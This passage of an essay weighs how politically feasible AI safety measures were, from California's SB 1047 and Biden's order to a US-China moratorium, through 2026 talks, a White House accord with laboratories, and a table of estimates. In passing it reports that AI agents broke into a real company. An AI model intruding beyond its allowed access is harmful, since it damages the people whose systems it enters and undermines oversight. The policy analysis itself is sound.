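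Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite Biden's order, Britain's November 2023 AI summit and the new safety institutes. But Trump had revoked the order more than a year before the paper appeared, and Leicht writes that the summits lost their focus on safety once France took over. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a state as a single rational player leaves out elections and domestic rivalries, and that even if both sides wanted an agreement, being unable to verify compliance could prevent one.

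### The talks and the accord of 2026

We can test these assumptions against the autumn of 2026, because by then AI agents had broken into a real company and the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace. After Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

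Four days later, and two years to the day after Newsom's veto, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. SB 1047 would have required annual audits of the developers among these companies from the start of that year.

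Both events fit the claim that governments had come to take the danger more seriously, but neither shows that either government wanted a moratorium. A channel for reporting incidents is useful even to two countries that intend to keep racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Trump said in the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In the model, the state that is ahead has the least to gain from racing, but the president of the leading state refused to slow down. He may have thought that the risk was small or that the lead was too short to protect the country, or he may have been thinking of investors and voters, whom the model leaves out.

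An offer of a mutual limit would be better evidence. If Washington and Beijing were in the middle range of the model, where each would stop if it trusted the other, at least one of them should have been looking for ways to verify such a limit. If both would refuse even a verifiable limit, trust was not the main obstacle. Amodei had publicly suggested an international speed limit, but no coordinated slowdown had followed by the end of November. It is hard to tell how a government would respond to a proposal that nobody has formally made to it, as with the ban on hydrogen bomb tests that nobody proposed to Stalin.

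### The verdicts

These figures are rough judgements. Each estimate of feasibility assumes that the measure had a serious sponsor.

| Measure | Objective conditions | Contemporary perceptions | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| California enacts SB 1047, September 2024 | Possible (99% confidence) | Considered and rejected, after some real hesitation (85%) | About 30%, or 22% including survival to the end of 2026 |
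| The United States halts training above GPT-4, 2023 | Possible with a new law (75%) | Raised and dismissed, with no bill (90%) | Below 1% |
| A president orders reports on large training runs, October 2022 | Possible (90%) | Hardly considered by anyone with the power to do it (75%) | About 25% |
| Biden's order stays in force after January 2025 | Possible (99%) | Considered and rejected by Trump (99%) | About 50% when Biden signed it, below 3% once Trump had won |
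| The EU adopts binding rules for general-purpose models, December 2023 | Possible, as the result shows | Considered and adopted | About 70% |
| The United States and China agree to a verified moratorium, 2023 | Not possible that year (85%) | Dismissed in Washington (90%) | Below 1% |
| The same, by December 2026 | Doubtful, since tools for verification were incomplete (60% that it was impossible) | Talks on AI, but no known offer of a moratorium (80%) | About 1% |

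The estimate for October 2022 is the least certain because nobody in power attempted what it describes. US officials restricted exports of AI chips to China that month, so they already saw that compute was important. But they were thinking about China's weapons, and someone would have had to persuade them that American companies' training runs deserved attention too, weeks before the release of ChatGPT made that easy to argue.
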